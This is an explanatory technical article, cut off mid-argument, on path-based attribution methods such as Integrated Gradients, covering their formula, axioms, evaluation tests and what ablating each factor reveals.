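# What drives the scores of path-based attribution methods: the factors of the formula and what removing each one shows

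## What do path-based attribution methods compute?

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. An image classifier, for instance, takes the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel and returns a score for each class it can recognise. Each intensity is a feature. For a given image and class, an attribution method gives every feature an attribution score, a number representing how much the feature raised or lowered the class score. Researchers usually display these scores as a heat map over the image.

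Path-based attribution methods score each feature by moving in small steps from a reference input, the baseline, to the real input and adding up how strongly the model's output responds to that feature along the way. For images, the baseline is typically plain black. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Integrated Gradients (IG), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They also used it to find faults in networks, such as a question classifier in which the word "charles" triggered the answer type "yes/no". In a network that screens molecules, they found that several atoms with different neighbours got identical scores, and traced this to an architecture that did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

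### Why the gradient at the input can mislead

The gradient of a model is the list of its partial derivatives. The partial derivative for feature $i$, written $\partial f/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the output $f$ changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, this derivative is the coefficient $w_i$ everywhere, and $w_i x_i$ is an obvious measure of feature $i$'s contribution.

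A deep network is not linear, but close to a given point it behaves roughly as if it were, so one can try to borrow the recipe. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write the approximation as

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is a nearby reference point at which the output is zero. Under this recipe a feature gets a large score if it differs from its reference value and the output is sensitive to it. Both conditions have to hold.

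The trouble is that the gradient is local. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks that computes $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. With 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input, the output differs by 1, and $x$ must account for the whole difference because it is the only feature. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so a score based on the gradient at the input is also 0.

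A stretch on which the output hardly changes is called saturation, and the gradient there can understate the input's effect even when it isn't exactly zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, whose gradient at $x = 1$ is about 0.034, although the output rises by about 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$.

In deep networks the gradient is also noisy, so scores based on a single gradient are noisy too. Samek and colleagues ran consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell through VGG-16, an image classifier, and found that the gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster from frame to frame than the output did.

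### The path integral and Integrated Gradients

Path methods deal with saturation by taking the gradient at many points instead of one. Write $x'$ for the baseline and $x$ for the input. A path is a curve $\gamma(\alpha)$ through the space of possible inputs, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The score of feature $i$ is

$$A_i(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(\alpha))\;\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\;d\alpha.$$

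The first term under the integral is the model's gradient with respect to feature $i$ at the current point on the path. The second is the rate at which the path changes feature $i$ at that point. Their product is how fast the output changes because feature $i$ is moving, and the integral adds this up from the baseline to the input.

IG uses the straight line $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Every feature then moves at a constant speed, $x_i - x'_i$, which comes out in front of the integral:

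$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The difference in front of the integral is the displacement of feature $i$. The integral is the feature's average gradient, the mean of the model's gradient along the line. In the ReLU example, the path passes through the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is 1/2. The displacement is 2, so IG gives $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which is the full change in the output.

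For a real network nobody solves the integral exactly. A program cuts the line into $m$ equal steps, computes the gradient at each of the $m$ points and averages:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}.$$

With five steps on the ReLU example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.8. With 25 steps, the score is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network.

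The calculation changes only slightly for a curved path. The method multiplies each feature's gradient at each point by the change in that feature over the next step, then adds up the products along the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) computes scores this way, using a path that adds an image's large structures before its fine detail.

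### Completeness and the other axioms

IG scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Follow the output along the path as a function of $\alpha$ alone. By the chain rule its rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(\alpha))\;\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}.$$

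Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side gives $f(x) - f(x')$, and each term on the right gives one feature's score, so

$$\sum_i A_i(\gamma) = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness still holds for ReLU networks, despite their kinks, because the gradient exists almost everywhere. It can also be used to check the numerical approximation. If the scores do not roughly add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, as with the 0.8 above, the approximation needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend a baseline where the output is near zero, so that the scores add up to approximately the output itself.

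The derivation does not require a straight path. Every path between the same two endpoints gives the same total, but the division among the features can change completely. Sarpong and Commey use $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ as an example. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature 1/2. If the path instead raises $x_1$ to 1 first and then $x_2$, $x_1$ gets 0 because raising it has no effect on the output while $x_2$ is 0, and $x_2$ gets 1. Reversing the order swaps the scores. All three answers satisfy completeness, which is one reason completeness is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

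The 2017 paper places completeness among a set of axioms, properties that its authors think an attribution method ought to have:

- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Sensitivity(b): a feature on which the function does not depend gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however their insides differ.
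- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, get equal scores.

The gradient at the input fails sensitivity(a), as the ReLU example shows. Completeness implies sensitivity(a), because when only one feature changes, that feature's score must equal the whole difference in output.

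Sundararajan and colleagues state that if a method is guaranteed to have four of these properties (completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance), it must be a path method. This result comes from economics, where Eric Friedman proved it in 2004 for the problem of dividing a project's cost among its participants. Sundararajan and colleagues then prove that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

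That result covers only methods that use a single path, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms. One such average is the Shapley–Shubik method, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all possible orders. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives the entire change to $x_1$, while Shapley–Shubik gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Their practical objection to Shapley–Shubik is stronger. The number of orders is astronomical for any real image, and even a single order takes one call to the network per feature. Kim and colleagues add that the choice of a straight line does not come from any guarantee of faithfulness, that is, a guarantee that the scores reflect what the model relies on.

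### How researchers test the scores

Since the axioms leave this open, most papers in the field compare methods by experiment. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the most common experiments, the deletion and insertion tests, for image classifiers. Both tests rank the pixels by attribution score. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, highest score first, and records the probability of the class after each removal. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

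"Removing" a pixel means replacing it with something else, and the scores depend partly on the replacement. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because a classifier can mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon. They report that starting from the blurred copy raised the insertion scores of all methods.

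DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score. In *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), IG on the classifier ResNet-101 has an insertion score of 0.498 and a deletion score of 0.181, for a DiffID of 0.317. An insertion score of 0.900 and a deletion score of 0.583 would give the same DiffID, so it helps to have both scores. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) reports DiffID for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, and notes that image size directly affects the insertion and deletion tests.

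Comparing such figures across papers is risky. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) measures the class score before softmax, the function that turns raw class scores into probabilities, and the resulting areas can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Even within one paper, which method does best can depend on how pixels are ranked. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), a path from a blurred image to a sharp one does best when pixels are ranked by the absolute value of their scores, while the paper's own method gains most when the ranking takes sign into account.

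According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and so queries the model on similar images, but this is true only for the early part of the curve. As *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out, inserting the most important pixels is the same operation as removing all the less important ones, so with the same replacement values, a deletion run ends on the fully replaced image that an insertion run starts from.

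*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) describes a more basic limitation. If a feature already equals the replacement value, removing it changes nothing, so it cannot affect either score, however much the model relies on it. This happens to black pixels when the replacement colour is black. IG with a black baseline also gives these pixels a score of zero, because their displacement is zero, and a test that replaces pixels with black cannot detect when this score is wrong.

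Localisation tests compare the map with an outline or box that a person drew around the object. The simplest version, the pointing game, counts a hit if the map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. Other versions measure how much the top-scoring pixels overlap the object's mask. Petsiuk and colleagues treat localisation as a proxy at best. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and a map that correctly highlights the road then loses points.

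Stability is how little the scores change when the input changes slightly. A common measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the scores that any perturbation up to a fixed size $r$ can produce:

$$\max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r} \lVert A(y) - A(x)\rVert,$$

where $A(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$. Low values are better, but a method that returned the same map for every image would have a perfect result.

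Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two maps with each other. For a small window at the same place in maps $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean within the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two maps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The average over all windows is the SSIM of the pair, and identical maps get 1. It is useful for seeing how much a map changes when one part of the attribution formula is taken out. It gives no indication of whether either map is correct.

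None of these tests is a ground truth, and Sarpong and Commey state that no ground-truth attribution exists to measure against. They cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one metric often came last on another. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could think of no empirical test that separated two possible causes of a drop in the network's score after pixels are removed. The score may drop because the attribution correctly identified important pixels, or because the network has never seen an image altered in that way. Researchers can come closest to a ground truth by planting a known shortcut in the training data, confirming that the model uses it, and checking whether the map highlights it, but this gives a right answer only for the planted feature.

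### A product of ingredients

An IG heat map is hard to interpret because each score is a product of two factors, and only one of them depends on the model. The displacement is the input minus the baseline, which anyone can compute without the network. The average gradient requires the network, but the analyst chooses the baseline and path that determine where the gradients are taken.

Suppose one pixel has a displacement of 0.9 and an average gradient of 0.002, and another has a displacement of 0.1 and an average gradient of 0.018. Both score 0.0018, so they look the same on the map, but the first gets its score mostly because it is bright against a black baseline, and the second because the network is nine times as sensitive to it as to the first. Parts of the path also contribute unequally to the scores. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan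 and colleagues (2020) found that gradients from the saturated stretches, where the output barely changes, contribute disproportionately.

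## Into which factors does the formula split?

The product of displacement and average gradient describes IG only. The general path integral also covers curved paths, and some methods add a weight to it:

$$A_i = \int_0^1 w(\alpha)\;\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(\alpha))\;\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\;d\alpha.$$

Here $d\gamma_i/d\alpha$ is the path direction and $w(\alpha)$ is the path weighting, which makes some parts of the path count more than others. In IG, the weight is 1 and the direction equals the displacement everywhere on the path.

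The baseline and the shape of the path determine the direction and where the program computes the gradient, but they have no term of their own in the formula. Most software processes the scores further before drawing a heat map, for example by taking absolute values or summing over colour channels.

Other papers divide the calculation differently. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) splits gradient methods into the steps of modifying the input, interpreting the gradient (with or without its sign) and aggregating the results. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) writes the scores as output increments distributed by weights. The choice of split matters for factor ablation because an experimenter can only remove something that the formula contains as a separate term.

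### One example, one change at a time

Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 2. The straight line from baseline to input passes through the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient of $f$ is $(x_2, x_1)$, which is $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$ on this line and averages (0.5, 1). Multiplying this average by the displacement, (2, 1), gives IG scores of (1, 1), which add up to 2 as completeness requires.

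The table changes one factor at a time. In every row, the output is still 2 higher at the input than at the baseline, so scores that sum to 2 are complete.

| Factor | Depends on | Change | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain IG) | | | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Displacement | input and baseline | leave it out | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 |
| Gradient | model, at points set by baseline and path | replace it with 1 | (2, 1) | 3 |
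| Path shape | analyst; model in some methods | move $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Baseline | analyst; input or model in some methods | start from (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Path weighting | analyst; model in some methods | weight by $\alpha$ | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 |
| Final processing | analyst | take absolute values | (1, 1) | 2 |

As with the input (1, 1) earlier, the feature that moves second is credited with the whole change. With the baseline at (2, 0), $x_1$ does not move at all, and the scores are the same. You cannot tell from the scores (0, 2) alone which of the two changes produced them.

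The scores still satisfy completeness after a change of baseline or path, as long as they use the new path's own direction and weight every stretch equally. Leaving out the displacement or the gradient generally breaks completeness, but rescaling the scores can easily hide this. Multiplying (0.5, 1) by 4/3, or (2, 1) by 2/3, brings the sum back to 2, so a correct total doesn't prove that all the factors are present.

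### What each factor depends on

For IG, the analyst usually picks the baseline once, for example a black image, which is the same for every model and input. A blurred copy of the input depends on the input. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, construct a baseline that depends on the model too. They start at the input and take small gradient steps that bring the network's internal representation of the image closer to its representation of a reference image from another class. The last image they reach is the baseline, and the images along the way form the path.

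Each step of the path in IG² follows a gradient of the network, whereas IG's displacement does not depend on the network. The IG² score therefore multiplies one model gradient by another, and removing the path direction would remove information about the model, so results from ablating IG's displacement do not apply to IG². Guided IG, which moves the features with the smallest partial derivatives first, also has a path that depends on the model, although its usual baseline is plain black.

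The weighting is typically a function that the analyst writes down. Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, used $w(\alpha) = e^{\alpha}$, which counts gradients at the input end about 2.7 times as much as those at the baseline. In the running example this doubles both scores, to (2, 2). They prove that any such weighting preserves implementation invariance, linearity, symmetry and sensitivity(b). Completeness is the casualty. The scores now fall short of the output difference by

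$$R = \int_0^1 (1 - w(\alpha))\,\frac{d}{d\alpha}f(\gamma(\alpha))\,d\alpha,$$

a formula from Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*. A negative $R$, such as the −2 that $e^{\alpha}$ produces here, means the scores overshoot. The gap disappears if the weight is 1 wherever the output is changing, or if the errors happen to cancel. Scaling the weights so that they average 1 is not enough: $w(\alpha) = 2\alpha$ averages 1, and the scores in the example still add up to 2.67.

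A program can also introduce weights by accident. If it spaces its steps unevenly, for example with more of them near the baseline, it still approximates the same integral as long as it multiplies each gradient by the length of its step. Averaging the gradients instead gives more weight to the part of the path where the steps are denser.

The gradient depends on the model and on which output the analyst chooses to differentiate. For a classifier, this is usually either the raw class score (the logit) or the probability after softmax. The gradient of a probability also contains the gradients of all the other class scores. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared the two choices on classifiers trained with some images that carried a trigger pattern and a false label, so that the classifiers predicted that label when the trigger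 appeared. One test replaced the top-ranked pixels of a triggered image with those of the clean original and checked whether the false prediction persisted. Another measured how much of the trigger the top-ranked pixels covered. IG and three related methods did better on logits than on probabilities, and the gap narrowed as the number of classes grew.

### Final processing is a factor too

For a colour image, IG returns three scores per pixel, one for each channel, and to draw a heat map, these must be combined into one. If the scores are 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1, their sum is 0.1, the sum of their absolute values is 0.7, the largest absolute value is 0.3 and the Euclidean norm is about 0.44. Only the plain sum preserves completeness, but it is also the only one in which scores of opposite sign cancel, so it can make a pixel look unimportant when two of its channels matter a lot. *There and Back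 Again* (2020) discusses options of this kind for saliency methods in general.

Taking absolute values has no effect in the running example, where both scores are positive, but it can matter a lot in real maps. The backdoor benchmark compared signed and absolute scores on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. Three gradient-based methods did better with absolute values on all three datasets. IG and its relatives depended less on absolute values as the images got darker. For the main comparison, the benchmark used absolute values for the gradient-based methods and signed scores for the path-based ones, to preserve completeness. This choice is defensible, but it means that a gap between IG and a plain gradient in those results comes from both the formula and the processing.

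*Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) shows how much can depend on this step. The study compared scaled, absolute and positive-only versions of the scores for heart recordings, using the same model throughout. Absolute values worked best for attributions on the standard 12-lead recording. When the study mapped those attributions onto the 3D reconstruction, scaled values gave the best overlap, and absolute values lowered a rank correlation to −0.07.

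The score also depends on when the program discards the sign. Take a feature with a displacement of 1 and a gradient of +1 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second. Its score is 0 if the program takes the absolute value after adding up the steps, but 1 if it takes the absolute value at every step before adding. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) examined taking the absolute value before aggregation in methods that combine a network's internal activation maps. In one of them, Grad-CAM, this produced silhouettes of the salient objects that were unrelated to the predicted class. These methods are not path-based, so the result suggests a risk for IG but doesn't measure it.

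*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines SmoothGrad as the average of the explanations computed for many copies of the input, each with random noise added. If SmoothGrad is applied to IG with a fixed baseline, the scores add up to the average output over the noisy copies minus the output at the baseline, so they still satisfy a version of completeness. VarGrad takes the variance of the same explanations instead of their mean, so its scores have no sign and don't add up to any particular total.

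Processing becomes a confound when a paper changes it along with something else. The dementia study weighted the path and also clipped the scores at the 60th and 95th percentiles. It reports sharp, stable maps of brain scans but shows no maps with equal weights or without clipping, so the sharpness could come from either step.

### Why the factors do not come apart cleanly

Replacing the baseline in the running example changes several quantities at once. Moving it from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes the displacement from (2, 1) to (0, 1) and the points on the path from $(2\alpha, \alpha)$ to $(2, \alpha)$. The average gradient goes from (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 2). The score of $x_1$ falls to zero because its displacement is now zero, and the score of $x_2$ doubles because its average gradient doubles. In a real network, the displacement and the average gradient usually both change for the same feature.

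*Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* gives an example that isolates the baseline's effect on the gradients. The function is $x_1 + 4x_2 + 1$ when both features are at most 1, and $4x_1 + x_2 + 2$ when both are above 1. For the input (1.5, 1.5), IG with baseline (0, 0) gives scores of (3, 4.5), so $x_2$ ranks higher. (The paper prints 3.5 and 6.5, which do not follow from the formula.) With baseline (3, 3), the scores are (−6, −1.5), so $x_1$ has four times the magnitude of $x_2$. With each baseline, the two features have equal displacements, so the reversal comes entirely from the gradients.

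The two effects can be separated artificially by mixing factors from different runs. Multiplying the displacement from baseline (0, 0) by the average gradient from baseline (2, 0) gives scores of (1, 2). The difference from the original (1, 1) is due to the new gradients alone. However, the mixed scores violate completeness because they add up to 3.

Baseline and path weighting can even be the same change under two names. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues drew many baselines at random along the straight line from the original baseline to the input, ran IG from each and averaged the scores. A gradient at position $\alpha$ enters the calculation only for baselines that lie before $\alpha$. Its weight in the average is therefore the probability of drawing such a baseline, and with uniform sampling that is $\alpha$ itself:

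$$\frac{1}{x_i - x'_i}\,\mathbb{E}_s[\text{IG}_i(x; b_s)] = \int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad b_s = x' + s(x - x').$$

In the running example, the baseline at position $s$ gives each feature a score of $1 - s^2$, which averages 2/3, matching the weighted row of the table. Experiments on the scores could not distinguish whether an improvement came from averaging over baselines or from weighting the path. This equivalence holds for baselines on that line. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) weights baselines in general, which need not be equivalent to weighting any single path.

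### When the direction varies

The simple product of displacement and average gradient fails on a curved path. Let the path in the example be $(2\alpha, \alpha^2)$, which still runs from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The direction for $x_2$ is now $2\alpha$, so $x_2$ moves slowly at first and quickly at the end. The scores are (2/3, 4/3), but the simple product gives (2/3, 1), which sums to 5/3 instead of 2. The product is too small for $x_2$ because $x_2$ moves fastest where its gradient is largest, and averaging the two separately does not account for this. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses a fixed displacement in this way for a path that changes several internal activations of a network together, so it does not assume completeness.

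*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction can vary even when the points stay on the straight line. The method is for data in which some features cause others, as when one gene regulates another. The user supplies a graph of which feature causes which, and an auxiliary model predicts each feature from its causes. The method then splits each feature's movement into the part predicted from its causes, which adds to the causes' scores, and the remainder, which counts as the feature's own movement.

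Suppose $x_1$ causes $x_2$ in the running example, and the auxiliary model predicts $x_2$ as $x_1^2/4$. At position $\alpha$, $x_1$ is $2\alpha$, so the prediction is $\alpha^2$, while $x_2$ is actually $\alpha$. The remainder is $\alpha - \alpha^2$, which changes at the rate $1 - 2\alpha$. This direction is positive on the first half of the path and negative on the second. The direct score of $x_2$ is

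$$\int_0^1 2\alpha\,(1 - 2\alpha)\,d\alpha = -\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

$x_1$ gets its usual 1 plus 4/3 for its effect through $x_2$, for a score of 7/3. The total is still 2. The model, points and gradients are the same as in IG, but the scores change from (1, 1) to (7/3, −1/3). Multiplying the averages does not reproduce the direct score of $x_2$, because the average direction is 0 and the average gradient is 1, which gives 0.

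The method computes the remainder only at the sampled points, so it estimates the remainder's rate of change by subtracting the previous value from the current one and dividing by the step size. This adds a numerical error that IG does not have. On synthetic data with 100 steps, the scores missed the correct total by 0.14% to 0.20% on average, compared with less than 0.00001% for IG. Doubling the number of steps roughly halved the error. Completeness holds exactly in the limit of infinitely many steps, so a small gap of this kind is not evidence that a factor is missing.

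The method deliberately breaks sensitivity(b). A feature the model never uses can get a score because it causes one the model does use. The direction here carries information about the data, or about the user's beliefs about the data. Michiels and colleagues say the method is not meant for debugging a model's idiosyncrasies.

### No factor has a fixed share of a product

An IG score is a product rather than a sum, so we can't say what percentage of it comes from the displacement. In the running example, $x_1$ scores $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. Replacing the displacement with 1 halves the score, and replacing the gradient with 1 doubles it. Both results depend on choosing 1 as the neutral value, so neither measures a factor's share of the score.

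Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Write $d_i$ for the displacement of feature $i$ and $\bar{g}_i$ for its average gradient. Then $\log|A_i| = \log|d_i| + \log|\bar{g}_i|$, and the variance across all the features of an input splits into three terms:

$$\text{Var}(\log|A|) = \text{Var}(\log|d|) + \text{Var}(\log|\bar{g}|) + 2\,\text{Cov}(\log|d|, \log|\bar{g}|).$$

The covariance belongs to both factors, and it can be large. With logarithms to base 2, the displacements in the example become (1, 0) and the average gradients (−1, 0). Each has a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is −0.25, so the two variances plus twice the covariance total 0, as they must for two equal scores. Since the scores don't vary even though both factors do, assigning a percentage to either factor would be meaningless. In less extreme cases, it is still best to report all three terms and the number of features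 left out, because the logarithm is undefined where the displacement or the average gradient is zero.

Other measurements show how much the map changes when a factor changes. Rank correlation compares the order of the features before and after the change. For comparison, Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues on six attribution methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. SSIM compares the maps as images, and deletion and insertion scores can show whether the new ranking is better.

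A deletion test that turns pixels black cannot measure the importance of pixels that are already black. When the displacement is removed from the formula, such a pixel can rank at the top, and the map then does worse on the test even if it is right about the pixel.

Removing a factor can also change the scale of the scores, which makes raw measures of noise misleading. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues modelled the gradient along the path as a smooth signal plus random noise, and proved that weighting by $\alpha$ cuts the variance of the scores to a third. In their simulations of three small functions, with 1,000 trials each, the ratio of weighted to unweighted variance was between 0.334 and 0.339. But the weighting also shrinks the scores. For one of the three functions, which is linear and so has a constant gradient, the scores halve while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to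 58% of its former value, so the noise relative to the score rises by about 15%. For $x_1x_2$, whose gradients grow along the path, the relative noise falls by about 13%.

### Ways to take a factor out

Removing the displacement means setting it to 1 for every feature. Any other constant produces the same ranking with a different total, so for rankings, removing the displacement is the same as replacing it with a constant. A baseline or a path can only be replaced with another, because IG is not defined without one.

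Replacing the displacement with a constant also makes the scores depend on the features' units. If $x_1$ is a length and the analyst switches from metres to centimetres, its displacement grows a hundredfold and its average gradient shrinks a hundredfold. Its IG score stays the same, but a ranking by average gradient alone could change. Leaving out the displacement is therefore informative only for features on a common scale, such as pixel intensities, and even these lose their common scale if preprocessing rescales the colour channels differently.

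Replacing a factor with noise tests whether its particular values matter, provided that the noise has a similar spread. Shuffling the factor's values is a simple way to keep the spread, since it only assigns them to the wrong features. In the running example, the shuffled displacement is (1, 2) and the scores become (0.5, 2). One shuffle is weak evidence, so the experiment needs many. The control can also preserve part of the structure. The circuit study removed the 10,000 highest-scoring weights from a network and compared the damage with that from random removals that kept each weight matrix's share of the total attribution. Removing the top-scoring weights did more damage than the average control in 16 of 18 conditions. Since the controls matched each matrix's share, that advantage has to come from the ranking of weights within the matrices.

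Crossing two factors in a grid is more work, but it reveals interactions that single replacements miss. Researchers have done this with baselines and paths, and a small version fits the running example:

| | Straight line | $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Baseline (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

With the baseline at (0, 0), $x_1$ gets either half the total or nothing, depending on the path. With the baseline at (2, 0), the baseline differs from the input only in $x_2$, and the path makes no difference. An experimenter who tried different paths with only one of these baselines would conclude that the path matters a great deal or that it is irrelevant, depending on the baseline used.

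## How much of the result comes from the input-minus-baseline multiplier?

The displacement is the obvious factor to suspect because it does not depend on the network. In a photo of a pale bird against dark foliage, with a black baseline, the displacements are large on the bird and small on the foliage, whatever the classifier computes. A viewer who sees the bird in an IG map may still conclude that the classifier found it. Some researchers have scrambled the network to see how much of the map remains, and others have removed the displacement from the formula.

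### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that networks with random weights produce explanations much like those of trained networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a longer paper from largely the same group, replaced that paper and introduced two randomisation tests.

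In the weight test, the experimenter replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, recomputes the map and compares it with the original, then repeats this for each layer below until all the learned weights have been replaced. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photos. In the label test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels and trains a second network until it has memorised over 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method's maps stay the same under these tests, the method is useless for debugging, even if the maps look plausible.

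The plain gradient changed a lot in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at every ReLU, barely changed in the weight test. The result for IG depended on the measure. In the weight test, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and both SSIM and the Spearman rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high. The Spearman correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In the label test, the signs of the scores changed but the handwritten digit remained easy to recognise. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* therefore lists the gradient as passing and guided backpropagation as failing, and puts IG in neither group, although later papers often say that IG failed.

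The same paper also replaced the gradient with random vectors $u$ and $v$, multiplied each by the input $x$ feature by feature, and compared the products $x \odot u$ and $x \odot v$. On ImageNet photos, the two products stayed similar even when the random vectors differed drastically. The paper concludes that methods of this kind could mostly return the input when the gradient looks like noise. The experiment doesn't establish that the average gradient of a trained network is noise.

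A linear model makes the mechanism plain. For $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ at every point, so

$$\text{IG}(x) = (x - x') \odot w.$$

(The paper prints an extra factor of 1/2, which would break completeness.) If $w$ is random, the gradient map is white noise, while the IG map is a noisy copy of the image.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model, yet can look like a convincing explanation. The comparison applies less directly to IG than to guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps most resembled the edge detector's output. For IG, the displacement (input minus baseline) is enough to explain why the image shows through.

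However, image structure can also enter the map through the gradient. The paper analyses a one-layer network that slides a 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform region the same ones are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the set of active ReLUs changes, and the gradient changes with it. Because the network has no bias terms, dimming the image towards black does not switch any ReLU on or off, so the average gradient along the path from a black baseline equals the gradient at the input. Removing the displacement from IG would therefore leave these edges in the map, even if the filter were random.

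### Why the measures disagree

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who helped invent IG, defended it against the first of the two papers in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They traced the high similarity to two choices in the analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels that score zero for any network because they equal the baseline. These make up nearly 80% of the pixels in MNIST, a collection of small white digits on black.

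A small calculation shows how much these choices matter. Suppose half the pixels have displacement 0 and the other half 1, and we replace the gradient with independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Doing this twice, as if for two unrelated networks, gives two maps, $A$ and $B$, that contain no information about any model.

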